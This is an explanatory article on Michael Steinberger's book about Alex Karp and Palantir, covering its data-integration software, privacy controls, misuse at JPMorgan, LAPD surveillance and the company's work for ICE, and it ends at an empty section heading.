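# Surveillance and civil liberties in Michael Steinberger's book on Alex Karp and Palantir

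## The book, the company and the claim in the subtitle

Michael Steinberger's *The Philosopher in the Valley*, subtitled *Alex Karp, Palantir, and the Rise of the Surveillance State*, is a biography of the chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company. Steinberger is a contributing writer for The New York Times Magazine. Avid Reader Press, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published the book in the United States on 4 November 2025. Palantir sells software that lets governments and companies join and search data they already hold. Its customers include the CIA, the US armed forces, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE, the agency that arrests and deports immigrants) and manufacturers such as Airbus. Critics accuse the company of helping to build a surveillance state, meaning a state that can routinely track its population by collecting and combining personal data. The subtitle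 uses that phrase, which can mean several different things, but most of the book is about Karp.

### Steinberger's access to Karp

Steinberger and Karp were classmates at Haverford College, a small college near Philadelphia, but never spoke there. They met in April 2019, after the Times Magazine had assigned Steinberger an article on Palantir, as Steinberger (2026) recounts in *El filósofo de Silicon Valley*, the Spanish edition of the biography. Their first conversation, at Palantir's New York office, was off the record, and they went on to talk in New York, Washington, Paris and Vermont. The article, Steinberger's *Does Palantir See Too Much?* (2020), came out in October 2020, a few weeks after Palantir's shares began trading. It ran to about nine thousand words, but Steinberger felt there was more to say.

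In September 2021 Steinberger went to Karp's house in New Hampshire to propose a book. Karp answered that he expected someone to write one, and that it made sense to cooperate with an author he knew and liked. In the prologue, Steinberger says Karp cooperated mainly because he wanted recognition as the chief architect of the company's success. The press kept calling it "Peter Thiel's Palantir", after the investor who conceived it and chairs its board. Steinberger inferred this motive and reports no admission by Karp. Michael M. Rosen fairly objects, in the Free Beacon's *Karp's Quest to Save the Shire*, that Steinberger never explains how he knows it. Karp has since given a third reason, which draws on Steinberger's earlier writing about wine. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Is Alex Karp for real?*, that the right person to describe Palantir was someone who could describe differences of soil,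 light, year and grape. Karp also said that, after six years of interviews, he had not read the book.

Most of the interviews were in person, but many were by video or telephone. Karp could usually keep up a productive conversation for thirty to forty-five minutes before his attention wandered. Steinberger refused a standing offer to travel on Karp's private jet, partly because he feared accepting would damage the book's integrity. He spoke often with Karp's brother and interviewed his mother. Karp's father was too ill to be interviewed, and Karp would not put Steinberger in touch with the women he was seeing.

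This is unusually good access to a chief executive. It is weaker evidence on surveillance, because Karp can explain what Palantir intends, but its customers are the ones who know whom they look up. Steinberger had less access to them. When he asked the Los Angeles Police Department for interviews in 2019, it turned him down, and the 2020 profile relies instead on a sociologist who had observed the force over two years. He did watch several demonstrations of the software and interview former CIA analysts, some of whom were unimpressed by it.

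The profile also matters because the book reuses it. The outline of the fourth chapter in Book Summaries' *The Philosopher in the Valley* includes Karp's concession that every technology is dangerous, "including ours", and a Los Angeles police officer's remark about throwing a wide net. Both appeared in the magazine in 2020. Some of the evidence in the book, which was published in late 2025, therefore dates from 2019 and 2020, when Karp supported Joe Biden and described himself as a progressive. He has since come round to Donald Trump.

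### What the software does

Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he came to think that its methods for catching fraud might help the government catch terrorists. Palantir dates from 2003. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, provided some of the early money and gave Palantir's engineers access to CIA analysts who could try the product and criticise it. Karp, who had a law degree and a German doctorate in social theory but no training in computing or business, joined in 2004 and soon became chief executive. The company's two main platforms are now Gotham, first built for intelligence and defence, and Foundry, for companies and civilian agencies.

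Both do data integration, which means merging records from separate, incompatible databases so that people can search and analyse them together. The head of Palantir's London office described this to Steinberger as "plumbing work, basically". In his New Statesman review, *All your data belongs to us*, James Vincent (2025) calls Palantir "Google for chaotic organisations". For example, data integration could link a woman's records across three databases that each spell her name differently.

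| Database | Name | Date of birth | Phone | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle register | Catherine O'Neill | 4 March 1988 | none | Home address, number plate |
| Clinic billing file | Katherine ONeil | 4 March 1988 | ends in 0142 | Appointment dates |
| Police interview notes | Kate O'Neal | none | ends in 0142 | Friend of a robbery suspect |

An officer who searches the police notes for "Kate O'Neal" finds one line and no address, and a search of the vehicle register for the same spelling finds nothing. To integrate the three sources, engineers first convert the fields to a common format, so that the software can compare dates and telephone numbers written in different ways. The vehicle register and the clinic file have the same date of birth and nearly the same name, while the clinic file and the police notes have the same telephone number. The names in the vehicle register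 and the police notes are only vaguely similar, but the clinic file connects them. Searching for any of the three spellings now brings up a single profile, with an address, a car, a list of medical appointments and a friend under suspicion.

Linking the records lets the police learn where the suspect's friend lives and when she visits a clinic, which they could not have learned from their own notes, even though nobody has gathered a new fact about her. A mistaken match would spread just as easily. If the clinic's patient is another woman with the same birthday, officers may go to the wrong house. Network analysis extends this only slightly, using linked records to trace a person's relatives, friends, colleagues and other contacts.

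Real projects differ from this mainly in size. Vincent, unimpressed, paraphrases a CIA analyst in the book who praised Palantir essentially because a search for a name also returned misspelled versions. Book Summaries, drawing on the chapter about commercial customers, describes a multinational insurer with 100 databases that had recorded one customer's name in 100 different ways and could not tell whether the account made money. At an Airbus factory, five Palantir engineers merged 25 stores of data, according to the 2020 profile. The US health department's former chief information officer told Steinberger that Palantir merged around two billion data elements about Covid-19 for the department in less than three weeks. The customer also has to decide what kinds of things its records describe and how they relate, a scheme the trade calls an ontology. Benjamin Van Horrick, a Marine Corps officer,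 argues in his American Spectator review, *Flying Too Close to the Sun?*, that customers who have organised their data around Palantir's scheme find it very hard to leave.

In a PBS interview of January 2026, which Rogin and Corkery published as *New book offers glimpse inside world of controversial tech firm Palantir*, Steinberger said that Palantir does not collect, store or sell data, but helps organisations make better use of their own. He was correcting a common assumption that the data ends up with Palantir. He had been more guarded in 2020, when he wrote that Palantir "claims" not to store or sell client data. According to the profile, the data is held in cloud services or on the customer's premises, under the customer's control. However, Palantir's engineers work inside its customers' organisations and build the connections between databases, so they can handle personal data that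 the company does not own.

### Three meanings of the subtitle

A subtitle that links Palantir to the rise of the surveillance state could mean that Palantir itself watches people, that its software gives governments the power to track people, or that governments now use that power widely. The distinction is this reference's, not Steinberger's. It matters because evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

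To show that Palantir itself watches people, a reporter would have to find that it keeps or exploits personal data for its own purposes. On PBS, Steinberger corrected the misconception that this is Palantir's business, but some of the book's marketing encourages it. The German edition, *Der Unsichtbare*, has "the global surveillance state" in its subtitle, and its blurb introduces Karp as the man who knows everything about us and describes Palantir as trading in information.

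The claim about power is much easier to support, because it would be enough to show what the software can do and give evidence that the limits on its use are weak. It is also the claim Steinberger makes most plainly. He writes in the prologue that the software could enable mass surveillance, and that the first Trump presidency showed how powerful a weapon it would be in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar argument in the 2020 profile, calling the software a way for government to watch people ever more closely. In reply, Palantir has always pointed to its safeguards, which are access controls that let users see only what they are authorised to see and an audit trail that logs what they looked up or tried to look up.

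Wide use is harder to establish, because it takes facts about which records particular agencies have joined, how many people they search for, and under what rules. Steinberger comes close to asserting wide use when he describes Palantir in the prologue as a window onto a panoptic future that had already arrived. The image comes from the panopticon, a prison design in which one guard can observe every inmate. In 2020 he had applied the image to the screen on which a customer sees its merged data, but there it described what the software could do, not how often anyone used it.

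Steinberger is more cautious in conversation. In *New book explores the world of Palantir's CEO* (Inskeep, 2025), he agreed with the NPR host Steve Inskeep that ICE may have used Palantir's software to find a person it picks up on the way to work, but said that most of what the software does is "pretty benign". Finding selected people for arrest is a serious use of state power, but it is still some way short of routinely tracking a population. Steinberger also pointed out that customers, not Palantir, control how the technology is used, but added that putting it this way "kind of absolves Palantir of any responsibility". Accepting that customers have this control leaves open how much a supplier owes to the people in its customers' databases.

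### How much of the book concerns surveillance

The table of contents roughly indicates how much of the book is about surveillance. The text of the Spanish edition is 294 pages long (9 to 302), divided into a prologue, eleven chapters and an epilogue. Surveillance is the main subject of chapter 4, "Seeing Stones and Prying Eyes", whose 21 pages (99 to 119) cover the privacy controls, the police and a bank's misuse of the software. Chapter 7, "The Peter Problem", is 36 pages long (155 to 190), but it covers Thiel's politics as well as the ICE contract. The epilogue, which reaches Trump's second term, is 14 pages long (289 to 302).

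Chapter 4 and the epilogue make up about an eighth of the text. Adding all of "The Peter Problem", which is generous, brings the share to just under a quarter. Page numbers in the English editions will differ a little, but the proportions should hold. The subject also comes up elsewhere, such as in the chapter on Palantir's founding, which covers Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme for a vast counterterrorism dragnet that Congress stopped funding in 2003 over civil liberties concerns. But judging by the chapter outlines in Book Summaries and the longer plot summary in SuperSummary's *The Philosopher in the Valley*, most of the remaining pages cover Karp's childhood and education, the struggle to find investors and customers, a lawsuit against the US Army, the pandemic, Ukraine, and the effect on Karp of the Hamas attack of October 2023.

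The publisher originally promised a book "highlighting the risks to privacy and civil liberties" of big data, and asked whether society could have the good without the bad and, if not, what the trade-offs were. This early catalogue text, which gives a publication date of 25 February 2025, is preserved in a pre-publication bookshop listing, Blue Cypress Books' *The Philosopher in the Valley*. A later text, on Simon & Schuster's page for *The Philosopher in the Valley*, drops both the promise and the question and focuses on Karp's background and his readiness to discuss the ethics of his company's work. It mentions surveillance only in the first sentence, as one of several trends the book follows, and in the last, which describes Palantir's technology as "the leading edge of the surveillance state". The final American text, reproduced in Schweitzer's *The Philosopher in the Valley*, has much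 the same structure. For British readers the publisher advertised "a rich psychological portrait", in the wording that Times Bookshop carries. The early text still appears on Simon & Schuster's *The Philosopher in the Valley* page for a British e-book dated February 2026.

Catalogue copy is poor evidence of an author's intentions, since publishers often write it before the manuscript is finished. But the sequence does show that the subtitle is older than the emphasis on Karp, because the publisher was already using it when selling a book about privacy and kept it when the description changed. The delay helped the book, since one published in February 2025 would have missed nearly all of the second Trump administration's work with Palantir, including the ICE contract that journalists reported that April.

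### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers disagreed sharply about Steinberger's attitude to his subject. Rosen, in the Free Beacon, thinks the book combines a forthright account of Palantir's rise with a failed attempt to diminish Karp. He thinks Steinberger mistakes Karp's strengths for faults, above all Karp's support for Israel. Rosen believes Palantir is right to work with the security services, and he treats the passages on mass surveillance as one more grievance against the company without examining whether they are accurate. Van Horrick hardly mentions civil liberties and reads the book as a case study in how Western armed forces came to depend on one private firm.

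Kirkus Reviews' starred review, *The Philosopher in the Valley*, calls the book "a chilling portrait of genius in the yoke of authoritarianism" and says that Palantir's privacy controls "fell by the wayside in time". In support, it quotes only Steinberger's list of federal agencies that gave Palantir contracts, but winning a contract with the tax authority does not show that anyone removed the controls. Steinberger told PBS in 2026 that the software has them and that each client decides how rigorously to enforce them. The review turns his criticism of how the controls are enforced into a claim that they were abandoned.

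The most direct challenge to the subtitle came from the trade magazine Publishers Weekly, whose review, *The Philosopher in the Valley*, called the book scattershot and its discussion of the technology vague. Steinberger describes Palantir as arguably the world's most interesting company and possibly one of its most dangerous, a claim the reviewer found "overhyped and ill-supported". The Telegraph disagreed about the technology, at least in the line reprinted in Topping Books' *The Philosopher in the Valley*, which praises "an excellent look at what Palantir does". Vincent found the accounts of Palantir's projects well researched but dry, because the work itself is dull. He had no doubt that it was dangerous, and complained that the epilogue gives too little scrutiny to what Karp and Palantir have become under Trump.

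## Privacy controls in the software, and their use by a bank and by police

Karp has argued for some twenty years that good software can deliver both security and privacy, and access controls and the audit trail are the practical side of that argument. In the 2020 profile *Does Palantir See Too Much?*, Karp and Thiel said that early on they wanted Palantir to help protect the country from terrorism and to prove that technology could reconcile public safety with civil liberties. Karp called the second aim "Hegelian". In Hegel's philosophy, a conflict between two ideas can give way to a third that keeps what was right in both.

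Thiel drew Steinberger a graph on a whiteboard. One axis ran from "Dick Cheney", George W. Bush's vice-president, who stood for lots of security and no privacy, to "A.C.L.U.", which stood for lots of privacy but little security. The other ran from "low-tech", meaning crude and highly intrusive tools, to "high-tech", meaning tools that work better and intrude less. After 11 September it seemed inevitable to Thiel that Cheney's view would prevail, so the only open question was how good the tools would be. Cheney's policy with crude tools would probably crush civil liberties. Steinberger told Rogin and Corkery of PBS that Karp pitched better tools as a way for the police to find the bad guys without pulling in millions of innocent people.

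Thiel's claim is more modest than Karp's. He allowed that "maybe there were still trade-offs", though at a very different level, whereas a Hegelian solution would remove the trade-off. Both men seem to assume that an agency with a more precise tool will keep looking for roughly the same people, but it may look for many more if searching becomes easy.

In a letter to shareholders from early 2026, Karp still argued that software able to stop a terrorist attack may be "equally capable of preventing an unconstitutional intrusion" into citizens' private lives. Sleeper (2026) quotes the letter in a hostile essay, *U.S. Tech Lords' Market-Driven "Animal Spirits" Are Unleashing Spiritual Animus*.

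### Who sets the controls and who reads the logs

When a customer merges its databases, it also decides which users may see which records. A police force could let patrol officers see the vehicle register and its own interview notes, and restrict the clinic's billing file to a few detectives. A patrol officer who looked up Kate O'Neal, the robbery suspect's friend in the earlier example, would not see her medical appointments. But only the clinic file connected her name in the police notes to an address. If the force hides the file but leaves that link in place, the officer still learns where she lives.

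The audit trail logs users' searches so that they can be reviewed afterwards. The Los Angeles police policy on licence-plate searches gives an idea of what such a log should contain: the date and time, the plate or other search term, the username and the purpose. The policy appears in the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). ALPR stands for automated licence plate reader, a camera that photographs and stores the plates of passing cars.

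A log entry cannot show whether the stated purpose of a search was genuine. In the profile, Steinberger imagined an officer tracking his ex-wife's movements, and a detective using plate data to pressure a reluctant witness who was having an affair. Both might have permission to search plates, so the access controls would not stop them. The log would contain a username and perhaps a false reason, and nothing would happen until someone read it and asked questions.

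The Los Angeles police went years without auditing their staff's searches of licence plate data. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) found that none of the four law enforcement agencies it covered had done such audits. Los Angeles, where officers searched through a Palantir interface, had stored 320 million images. In 99.9 per cent of them, the car was not on any list of wanted vehicles when photographed. About 13,000 staff had access to this data. Sarah Brayne's *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the study behind much of what Steinberger writes about the force, put its entire workforce at just under 12,900, including civilians. Access controls therefore offered little protection, since they admitted essentially the whole workforce, although far fewer people had trained on Palantir itself (more than 1,300 across the region, according to Brayne).

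The auditor also told the force to check that its logs were complete and accurate enough to audit. The California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses* records that the force replied by citing an order it had issued in December 2020. By July 2026 its audit division had produced one report on plate data, in 2022, according to the Office of the Inspector General. Technical staff reviewed search terms every month, but they did not formally document these checks, which were meant to ensure administrative compliance, not to catch misuse. Officers by then searched plates through applications from Motorola and Flock Safety, so the neglect continued after Palantir's part in the system ended. This supports Palantir's view that enforcement is the customer's job, but it also shows that the safeguard may be worth little when the customer neglects that job.

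Steinberger makes much the same objection in the profile. Customers decide how vigilant to be, and Palantir says it does not police the use of its products. Rosen, in the Free Beacon, gives the company more credit, pointing to its "privacy engineering corps" of lawyers, social scientists and philosophers, which he writes was meant to ensure that nobody misused its tools. Such a team can improve the design, but it cannot ensure proper use if the company leaves use to the customer. On PBS, Steinberger summarized Karp's pitch as "trust me", but in practice people would have to trust every customer as well.

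### JPMorgan's surveillance of its own staff

JPMorgan Chase began working with Palantir in 2009. It used Metropolis, an early Palantir product for the financial industry, to look for misconduct among its employees. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek broke the story of what went wrong, and Steinberger retells it in the profile and in the book's fourth chapter. According to American Banker's *A breach from within*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, a former Secret Service agent named Peter Cavicchia led a team of 120 Palantir engineers at the bank. His group collected employees' emails, the locations of their company smartphones and their printer activity, and an algorithm flagged behaviour that looked suspicious.

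In 2013 the bank was trying to find out who had told The New York Times about a federal investigation into whether it had manipulated electricity markets. Cavicchia reportedly used Metropolis to read emails about the leak inquiry, some of them from top executives. The bank believed he shared their contents with a former executive it suspected of the leak. It forced Cavicchia to resign and gave him a severance package. It considered filing a suspicious activity report but decided not to, which was controversial among senior executives. JPMorgan declined to comment when the story came out.

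Steinberger calls Cavicchia "rogue" in the profile, and Book Summaries, in its outline of the chapter, says he allegedly ignored internal restrictions. On that account, the controls existed and the bank failed to enforce them. But American Banker reports that Cavicchia gained access to a range of security databases that had previously required separate authorisations, which makes the software harder to separate from the failure. Keeping databases apart is clumsy, but it means that anyone who wants to see all of them has to ask several times. Once the bank had merged them, it had to rebuild those barriers inside the software, and it evidently did not do so for Cavicchia, who was in charge.

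The spying was also similar in kind to the programme's normal work. The bank had set out to monitor its staff, and senior people objected when the monitoring reached them. A former JPMorgan security specialist who had worked with the team told Bloomberg that "everyone's a suspect, so we monitored everything", a remark repeated in SC Magazine's *Chase initiative to identify insider threats devolved into spying operation*. Executives grew suspicious of Cavicchia during the leak inquiry, but American Banker does not report that the audit trail helped to expose him. The bank dropped the programme but later became a Palantir customer again, according to Book Summaries.

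### What Brayne saw in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police are a harder case for Karp's defence, because most of what troubled Brayne broke no rules. The force began using Palantir in 2011. Brayne, then a doctoral student at Princeton, began studying the force in 2013. Over two and a half years, she interviewed and observed 75 people, rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, and watched analysts at work.

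Brayne found that people could end up in the system without ever having dealt with the police. When officers stop someone, they fill out a field interview card with the person's name, address, vehicle and any gang affiliation, and the back has space for anyone else who was there. These cards were among the first records the force put into Palantir. Network analysis then traces connections outwards from a person of interest. A Palantir employee made Brayne an anonymised version of a real police diagram, centred on a man called "Guy Cross". Lines connected him to cars, telephone numbers, addresses and people who might be a sibling, a lover or a co-worker. Officers could ask to be alerted when any of these people next came into contact with the police or another government agency.

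Brayne calls this the secondary surveillance network. Police and Palantir employees had often told her that a person needed some contact with the criminal justice system to be "in the system". The diagrams and the plate readers, which photograph everyone who drives past, proved them wrong. The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021), an article about Brayne's book *Predict and Surveil*, gives an example. Police used a plate reader outside a hospital emergency room to work out who knew the victims of violence, since friends or relatives often dropped off an injured person and sped away.

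In the most quoted remark from Brayne's research, a police captain told her that if robbers were hitting medical marijuana clinics, he could set an alert for "medical marijuana plus robbery plus male, black, six foot". An alert is a standing search. The software checks new records against it as they arrive and notifies the officer when one fits. A report of a tall Black man robbing a clinic would trigger the captain's alert, but a report of a burglary there would not. If the alert checks the whole report and not only the suspect's description, a tall Black man who witnessed a robbery could trigger it too. The physical description fits thousands of men in Los Angeles, so a match is weak evidence against any one of them. Access controls would still allow the alert, because the captain has permission to see every record involved and the controls do not check whether race belongs in the search.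 The alert would also look like routine police work in the audit trail.

The profile calls the speaker a captain, while Book Summaries calls him a detective. Brayne's article explains the discrepancy, because the speaker is a captain who imagines himself mid-remark as a detective in one division. The profile's quotation omits that part and his comment that the robberies happen "all over". Brayne uses the remark to show how alerts help detectives connect crimes across a city of almost 500 square miles. Steinberger says it "inadvertently confirmed the worst suspicions" about data in policing. Both readings are possible, but the captain began with "let's say", so he was describing an alert he could set, not one he had set.

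A demonstration by a Palantir engineer shows how innocent people can end up in the results. According to The Intercept, the engineer searched 140 million records for a hypothetical man of average build in a black four-door car. He narrowed them to 2 million, then to 160,000 and finally to 13 people, assuming along the way that the car dated from 2002 to 2005 and that the man was heavy-set, which does not fit the description. He then checked which of the 13 had been arrested before. If one man drove the car, at least 12 of the 13 are innocent, and if either assumption was wrong, probably all of them are. Checking for arrests directs attention to those the police had already arrested. When Brayne asked what happened in the case of a false positive, the engineer replied, "I don't know."

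Police also used the cards for predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Under a programme called Operation LASER, a person received five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for every police contact. A parolee with a gang affiliation therefore started with ten points, and two stops, one for jaywalking and one for not signalling, would bring him to twelve. A higher score made further stops more likely, and those stops raised the score. The force also bought forecasts of likely crime locations from PredPol, a separate company whose work critics sometimes group with Palantir's. LASER ended in 2019 and the PredPol contract in April 2020.

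Brayne did not think the police malicious, and she found plate readers and similar tools "plainly useful", according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Her article describes a series of copper wire thefts at three sites. Police drew a circle around each site in Palantir, set the times of the thefts, searched for plates the cameras had captured at all three, and found the car. This is very close to the narrow search promised at Thiel's "high-tech" end of the axis, which leaves other drivers alone, but it worked only because the cameras had already recorded those drivers.

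She also observed that the labour involved used to limit how many people the police could follow, and that the new tools weaken that limit. This is the most serious problem for Thiel's graph, which treats better technology as less intrusive. Even the record of searches can add to suspicion. One detective told Brayne that a national database, which she does not identify as Palantir's, showed him how often other users had looked up a name. He took repeated searches as a bad sign, saying, "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught."

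### Which police forces use Palantir

The profile reports that the New York and New Orleans police had both stopped using Palantir, and that by 2020 Los Angeles was the only major metropolitan force in the United States still using it. In New Orleans, people had raised concerns about the use of the data not long before. In New York, Book Summaries suggests, ordinary officers found the software too complicated when they only wanted to look up a licence plate. In Los Angeles, one sergeant told Brayne that the force's data analysis set-up looked good but was "worthless". This is evidence that Palantir had not taken over American policing by 2020. It is weaker evidence about privacy, since a force can drop an expensive product and keep watching people with something else.

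As of 2026, Motorola and Flock have replaced Palantir's interface for searching license plates in Los Angeles, though the police there may still use Palantir for other work. The police and sheriff's department in San Bernardino, California, both have Palantir contracts, according to the San Bernardino County Sentinel's *Civil Liberties Advocates Decry Local Police Agencies’ Intensifying Reliance*.

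Britain may now be the more important market. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir there, said in 2025 that it was working with almost a dozen police forces, though many refuse to confirm it, according to the campaign group Good Law Project. In May 2026 the mayor of London blocked a £50 million contract with the Metropolitan Police. Alliance News' *London mayor Sadiq Khan blocks GBP50 million Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026) reports that his deputy cited cost and value for money. Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* reports that the mayor's office has since allowed a twelve-month extension of an existing pilot while the force holds an open competition for a longer contract. The pilot uses Palantir's software to look for misconduct among the force's own staff, which is also what JPMorgan wanted from Metropolis.

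### Whether client control absolves Palantir

Steinberger's comments differ on how much of this is Palantir's responsibility. He compared the company's software to a toaster in The Guardian, saying, "If you burn your toast, you don’t blame the toaster." Sleeper quotes this remark and finds it too indulgent. Steinberger told Inskeep on NPR that he worried that pointing to the clients lets the company avoid responsibility.

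The toaster is a poor comparison because Palantir, unlike a toaster manufacturer, has sent staff to work with its customers. It had 120 engineers on Cavicchia's team, and the Los Angeles police often needed engineers, some of them Palantir's, to make sense of their data. Palantir also chooses its customers. Karp told Steinberger in 2020 that he had turned down the Saudi government over its human rights record, which suggests that he does not consider use solely the customer's responsibility. Karp also presents the privacy controls as a reason to trust the company, so he can hardly disclaim responsibility when they fail.

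A better argument for leaving control with clients is that if Palantir policed every search, its employees would have to see whom the police were investigating, and a private company would know far more about the public than it does now. Elected governments, not Palantir, should decide what officers may search for. But Palantir could make regular independent audits a condition of sale without reading any logs itself. Audits would not have stopped the captain's alert, since that would have taken a rule about race, but they would have dealt with the neglect that the state auditor found.

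Palantir is named after the seeing stones in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which lead some of their users to disaster. When Steinberger asked Thiel about the risk of abuse, Thiel argued that something "made by the good elves would ultimately be used for good". That argument depends heavily on the character of the makers, and Palantir's record in that respect is uneven.

In 2011 the hacker collective Anonymous released emails taken from another company. They showed that Palantir employees had been involved in a proposal to discredit WikiLeaks with misinformation and smear supporters such as the journalist Glenn Greenwald. Karp apologised to Greenwald personally but fired nobody, and later put the episode down to "growing pains". Palantir did fire an employee over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. The whistleblower Christopher Wylie claimed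 that Palantir had helped to harvest the data, while the company said that only one person in its London office was involved. Rosen regards this as one man's moonlighting and accuses Steinberger of exaggerating it, and the profile does not show that the company approved the work. The WikiLeaks plan is more damaging, because more than one employee took part and the company was slow to treat it as serious misconduct.

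In September 2019, Karp said in a talk in Washington that the police were justified in using facial recognition only to exonerate people. A few months later, The New York Times reported that Thiel had helped to finance Clearview AI, whose facial recognition app police departments were using to charge people with crimes. Thiel had invested personally, not through Palantir, but he was also Palantir's chairman. Steinberger wrote that the investment seemed to contradict Karp's position, and that it cast doubt on the sincerity of Thiel's own statements about privacy and civil liberties.

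## ICE, protests and employee dissent in Trump's first term

ICE made Palantir more controversial in Trump's first term than any other customer did. The agency had turned to the company years earlier, after a Mexican drug cartel murdered one of its agents. According to Palantir's account, which Steinberger gives in *Does Palantir See Too Much?*, its engineers merged the relevant data in 11 hours, and within two weeks the authorities had identified and arrested the killers. ICE then hired Palantir to manage data for Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), its division for crimes such as drug smuggling and human trafficking. Steinberger offers no other source, and Palantir has dated the work inconsistently. An internal company page, reproduced in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*, traces it to autumn 2010 and an effort called Operation Fallen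 Hero. In a letter to Amnesty International, Palantir (2020) wrote that its contracts with HSI began in 2011.

Palantir's relationship with ICE drew little notice under Barack Obama, when the company could describe it as help with catching traffickers. Immigration arrests were part of it even then. *The War Against Immigrants*, a report by the Latino advocacy group Mijente, describes a 2011 trial that was supposed to target transnational criminals and terrorists. The trial led to 1,416 arrests, 634 of them (45 per cent) for non-criminal immigration violations.

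Trump's promise to curb illegal immigration and Thiel's prominent support for his campaign brought the contract to public attention. In January 2017 more than 60 people gathered outside Palantir's headquarters in Palo Alto, California, to urge the company to resist any registry of Muslims and to keep its technology from being used in deportations. Palantir's one-sentence reply, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Trump stirs apolitical Silicon Valley*, ruled out taking part in a Muslim registry but did not mention deportations.

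### "We do not work for E.R.O."

Another ICE division, Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), handles deportations. In 2018 Palantir told The New York Times that the two divisions had distinct mandates and that "we do not work for E.R.O." Steinberger writes in the profile that this may have been technically true, but that it wrongly implied Palantir had no part in the crackdown.

HSI used two Palantir products. Investigative Case Management (ICM) held its case files and linked related records, and FALCON let agents search and analyse data. The Intercept's *Peter Thiel’s Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children* (2019) describes a May 2017 planning document for an ICE operation, which shows how work could pass from HSI to deportation officers. The operation was officially aimed at people smuggling, and it targeted the relatives of children who had crossed the border alone.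 ICE advised agents to record each child's arrival in ICM. If they learned enough about the child's family, they would send a new case through ICM to a local team of HSI agents and ERO deportation officers. The team would interview the relatives, seek criminal charges where it could, and administratively arrest anyone it met who was in the country unlawfully. An administrative arrest is for a civil violation and can lead to deportation without a criminal charge. ICE made 443 arrests in the operation, only 35 of them criminal.

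The Intercept concludes that ERO used Palantir's software, but the instructions it quotes are less definite. They call for HSI to record the children and for joint teams to receive the cases, so perhaps no deportation officer ever logged in. That possibility hardly helps Palantir, because access controls that keep ERO staff out of a system cannot stop HSI from passing on what it finds there.

The same distinction may explain a dispute over government documents. Amnesty International's *Failing to Do Right* (2020) quotes a 2016 privacy assessment by the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department: "ERO also uses ICM data to inform its civil cases". Palantir answered that the department's assessments were imprecise and sometimes inaccurate, that only HSI staff could query the two systems, and that it was trying to get the wording changed. Both descriptions may be accurate, since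 ERO could have used ICM data without querying ICM. But Palantir also told Amnesty that its software did not facilitate ERO's civil enforcement at all, which is very hard to reconcile with the 2017 operation.

HSI also made its own immigration arrests. In August 2019 it led raids on food-processing plants in Mississippi and arrested 680 people in one day. Vice's *Palantir’s CEO Finally Admits to Helping ICE Deport Undocumented* reports that two children were left alone for eight days because ICE had taken both their parents. Palantir pointed out that ICE promptly released 300 of those arrested on humanitarian grounds. Amnesty International replied that others were still in detention a year later and that ICE had deported some.

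Steinberger mentions the raids in the profile but doesn't say whether agents used Palantir's software. According to Book Summaries, the book goes further and names FALCON. Amnesty also reports that HSI used FALCON to plan workplace raids, citing a search warrant application from the Mississippi case and a government description of the software. Palantir conceded only that HSI sometimes used ICM for logistics and case information in workplace enforcement.

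Four months after the raids, Palantir was still relying on the division between HSI and ERO. *Controversial Startup Palantir Denies Assisting ICE With Family Separations* (Pressman, 2019) reports that a Palantir product manager, Ryan Beiermeister, called HSI a "distinct group" with no responsibility for ICE's controversial immigration enforcement, such as separating children from their parents at the border. HSI may not have run the border separations, but it had just led one of the most controversial immigration raids of Trump's presidency.

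### The "de minimis" remark and Mijente's reply

Karp gave a different answer in a CNBC interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020. He called finding undocumented people "a de minimis part of our work", meaning a part too small to matter. Steinberger took this to mean that the earlier denials no longer held. By September, Palantir was complaining that the press had taken Karp's remarks out of context to suggest that ERO used its software in deportations. In the longer quotation in Vice, Karp goes on to call the matter "a legitimate, complex issue" but does not retract his remark.

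Palantir's best evidence that the work was minor is that 1,525 of HSI's 44,069 arrests in 2018, or 3.5 per cent, were workplace arrests of undocumented people for civil violations. HSI arrested 3,191 child predators over the same period. Mijente's figure of 2,304 workplace arrests is higher, probably because it includes criminal arrests, but that would still be only about 5 per cent of the total. Neither figure covers arrests away from workplaces, like most of those in the 2017 operation. The Mississippi raids led to nearly half as many arrests in one day as Palantir's figure for all of 2018, so even a small share of HSI's work could affect a great many families.

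Jacinta González of Mijente told Steinberger that Karp's remark was "totally false" and that Palantir's software was integral to the crackdown. She noted that ICE called the software "mission critical". The phrase is weaker evidence than she suggests, because HSI staff used ICM for all their daily work, including timesheets, and would have needed it even if they had never arrested an immigrant.

She also said that raids had become much more targeted and that agents seemed to know exactly whom they wanted and where to find them. She inferred that ICE had obtained a lot of personal data and better tools for analysing it. But Mijente itself reported that mass raids often led to the detention of as many "collaterals", people the agents happened to come across, as intended targets. Mijente had better evidence about particular operations. With a research firm, Empower, it found that ICE had told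 agents preparing for a huge planned operation in 2017 to download the mobile version of FALCON. Agents also used it in raids on 7-Eleven shops. Mijente thought FALCON had probably played a similar role in all workplace raids, which is plausible but goes beyond the cases it documented.

### Protests and the employees' letter

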